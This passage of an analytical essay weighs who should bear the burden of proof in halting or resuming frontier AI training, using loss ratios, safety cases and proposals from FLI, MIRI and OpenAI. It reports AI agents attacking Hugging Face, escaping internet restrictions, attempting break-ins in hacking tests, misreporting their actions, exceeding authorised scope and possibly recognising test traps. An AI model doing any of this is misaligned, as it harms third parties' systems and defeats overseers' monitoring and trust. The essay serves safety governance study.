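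The losses from a halt belong in the loss ratio, as part of the loss from a false failure, and they depend on how long the halt lasts. Holding a run for a week while evaluators finish their tests does far less harm than stopping it for a year, so the loss ratio is higher for the short hold. A developer can reasonably pause for a week over a small probability of danger that wouldn't justify a year-long halt.

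Critics also warn that a strict burden would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones reach dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it weakened its own duty to pause. This is a good argument against a burden that one company takes on alone, but a weaker one against a rule for everyone. Pachocki wants existing company policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until then. But a rule in only one country could still let reckless developers elsewhere get ahead, which is why the strictest proposals are international.

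### What the proposals would accept

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by many prominent scientists and public figures, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until the work has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably.

Consensus is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose nine scientists in ten are sure that a project is safe and the tenth puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Most people would call that a broad consensus, yet the average estimate of the risk is 5%, which is acceptable only to someone with a loss ratio of 19 or less. The requirement of public support concerns consent rather than evidence, since most of the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

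A month later, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's limit, and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. According to its summary, the halt would end when AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, misuse and conflict, a condition that, taken literally, requires zero risk.

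OpenAI proposed something less strict in late 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. The post calls for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows.

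OpenAI would base the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A perplexity of five means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to underperform on deliberately during training. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their values and that the measure misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

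To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. This is sensible because monitoring seems to get harder as models improve, which would make the check harder to pass for a capable model than for a weak one. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because the models can now do more without writing anything down. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't set the threshold or explain how to pass the check, and InfoCom adds that enforcement and the role of governments remain open.

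| Proposal | Who has to show it | To whom | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Anyone who wants the ban lifted | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong public support | The ban continues |
| MIRI draft agreement | Anyone who wants the halt lifted | The member states | Development without the named risks | The halt continues |
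| *Affirmative safety* | The developer | A regulator | Risk below a set number | No development |
| Barnett and Thiergart | The developer | Outside experts | Assumptions hold with "very high probability" | Development stops |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developer | Left open | "Adequate" safeguards | No crossing of the threshold |

All five presume danger. Only *Affirmative safety* gives numbers, and only as illustrations. We can't tell whether OpenAI's version is the easiest to satisfy until someone says who decides what is adequate. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, which might make that decision. A body run by the developers would have the same conflict of interest as their internal reviews.

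### OpenAI's restarts

OpenAI applied such a condition to itself in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models from executing code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company had also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. The largest planned run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller tests to check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning that the models behave as intended.

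The same post sets a rule for inconclusive evidence. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

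OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the restart in one clause, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. This justification is about process, like the certification of aircraft software, and comes with no error rate. The post does give some evidence of GPT-6 Astra's alignment. In simulated hacking tests with tempting shortcuts, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

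Sol served as a positive control here. But if there were 50 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or 58 attempts among a thousand agents. Astra might also have recognised the trap. The restarted run was for later versions of Astra, so the evidence covered a predecessor of the model it would produce. GPT-6 Astra's good results didn't carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its own actions and worse at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which may or may not have come from the restarted run.

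Training halted again about three weeks after the restart. On 20 September an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and, the Associated Press reported, promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This condition puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also decides whether it has met that burden, and the condition sets no numerical confidence level. Although the incident was minor, it showed that requirements could be in place and still fail to serve their purpose.

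Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, thought OpenAI was wrong to assume that training must go on and merely try to minimise incidents, when outsiders expected it to guarantee before training that it wouldn't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some risk if the damage is limited and OpenAI pays for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited. Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Under such an order, OpenAI would have to satisfy those third parties, but the state would first have to persuade the court.

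On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

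The procedure is more specific than the standard. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. A newly discovered flaw that might undermine the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

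The vetoes make false passes less likely and false failures more likely. If three reviewers each stop 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, and judge independently, together they stop 94% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones. In practice the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so the gain is smaller. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would give reviewers more data on rare failures.

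By November OpenAI had extended the review from training to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient". Anthropic delayed preliminary training of new models by six weeks and, InfoCom reports, said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

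### How sure a safety case can be

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development, including training, as well as to release, and uses "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable. A case for resuming a run starts with the claim that resuming is safe enough and divides it into smaller claims, such as that the model can't escape its environment and that monitors would notice an attempt. The developer must support each smaller claim with evidence, such as test results or security reviews.

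If a safety argument needs every claim to be true, doubt about each claim lowers confidence in the whole argument. Suppose the ten assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list are each 95% certain. The chance that all ten hold is about 60% if they are independent, and only 50% if no two can be false together. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, a developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each assumption. If an assumption fails, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, but the model may still be safe, so 60% confidence in the argument does not imply a 40% probability of danger.

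Backup arguments, such as separate ones for containment, monitoring and alignment, reduce doubt, but the safeguards may fail together, as separately written versions of aircraft software can. Greater capability is a likely cause, since a more capable model would be better at both escaping containment and hiding its reasoning from monitors.

In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify this kind of confidence in a safety case for the claim that a model couldn't help much with cyberattacks. They followed a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the people building the case look for *defeaters*, reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and either answer each one or record it as remaining doubt. To estimate confidence in the individual claims, they had language models act as a panel of experts who gave estimates, read each other's reasoning and then revised their estimates.

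Barrett and colleagues concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying improves the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. The panel makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily accurate, since copies of similar models are likely to share blind spots. OpenAI's written dissents are also a way to find defeaters. They would be more useful if dissenters also had to put a number on the remaining doubt, because a reviewer could compare it with an acceptable limit.

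### One decision under both burdens

Suppose a developer has halted a run and tested the latest version of the model on a dangerous task. As before, a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a safe one in 2%. The model succeeded once in 20 attempts. A dangerous model would produce this result 27.0% of the time and a safe one 27.2% of the time, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing about which kind it is.

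They therefore still believe what they believed before. Some point to the previous model's weak results and put the probability of danger at 2%. Others point to the speed of recent progress and put it at 40%. If the developer bears the burden, it has to show that the probability is acceptable even by the higher estimate. If critics bear it, they have to show that it is unacceptable even by the lower one. The cost rule sets the limit:

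| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Developer bears the burden | Critics bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Resume | Resume |
| 10 | 9% | Stay halted | Resume |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Stay halted | Stay halted |

The burden of proof changes the outcome only at a loss ratio of 10, where the limit falls between the two estimates. At a ratio of 1, even the pessimists should accept a restart, and at 1,000, even the optimists should refuse one. A conventional test at 95% confidence does not show this, because with such a result the verdict depends on which hypothesis is the null, whatever the loss ratio.

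Reviewers can assign the burden of proof by comparing the expected loss from each mistake. In this example, they count an unnecessary halt as a loss of 1 unit and a dangerous restart as a loss of 10. If the true probability of danger is 40%, restarting has an expected loss of 4 units and staying halted 0.6, so wrongly restarting adds 3.4. If it is 2%, staying halted has an expected loss of 0.98 and restarting 0.2, so wrongly staying halted adds 0.78. The developer should bear the burden here because wrongly restarting adds more. But if the higher of the two estimates were 12% instead of 40%, wrongly restarting would add only 0.32, and the burden should fall on the critics.

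More testing can also resolve the disagreement. At a loss ratio of 10, the developer would need 23 more attempts without a success to persuade the pessimists, and a safe model has a 63% chance of producing that result. A success on the next attempt would give the critics just enough evidence to persuade the optimists. At a loss ratio of 1,000, the developer would need 77 attempts without a success, and the chance of that with a safe model is only 21%. A developer facing that ratio would have to plan a much longer test that allows some successes, or find a different kind of evidence.
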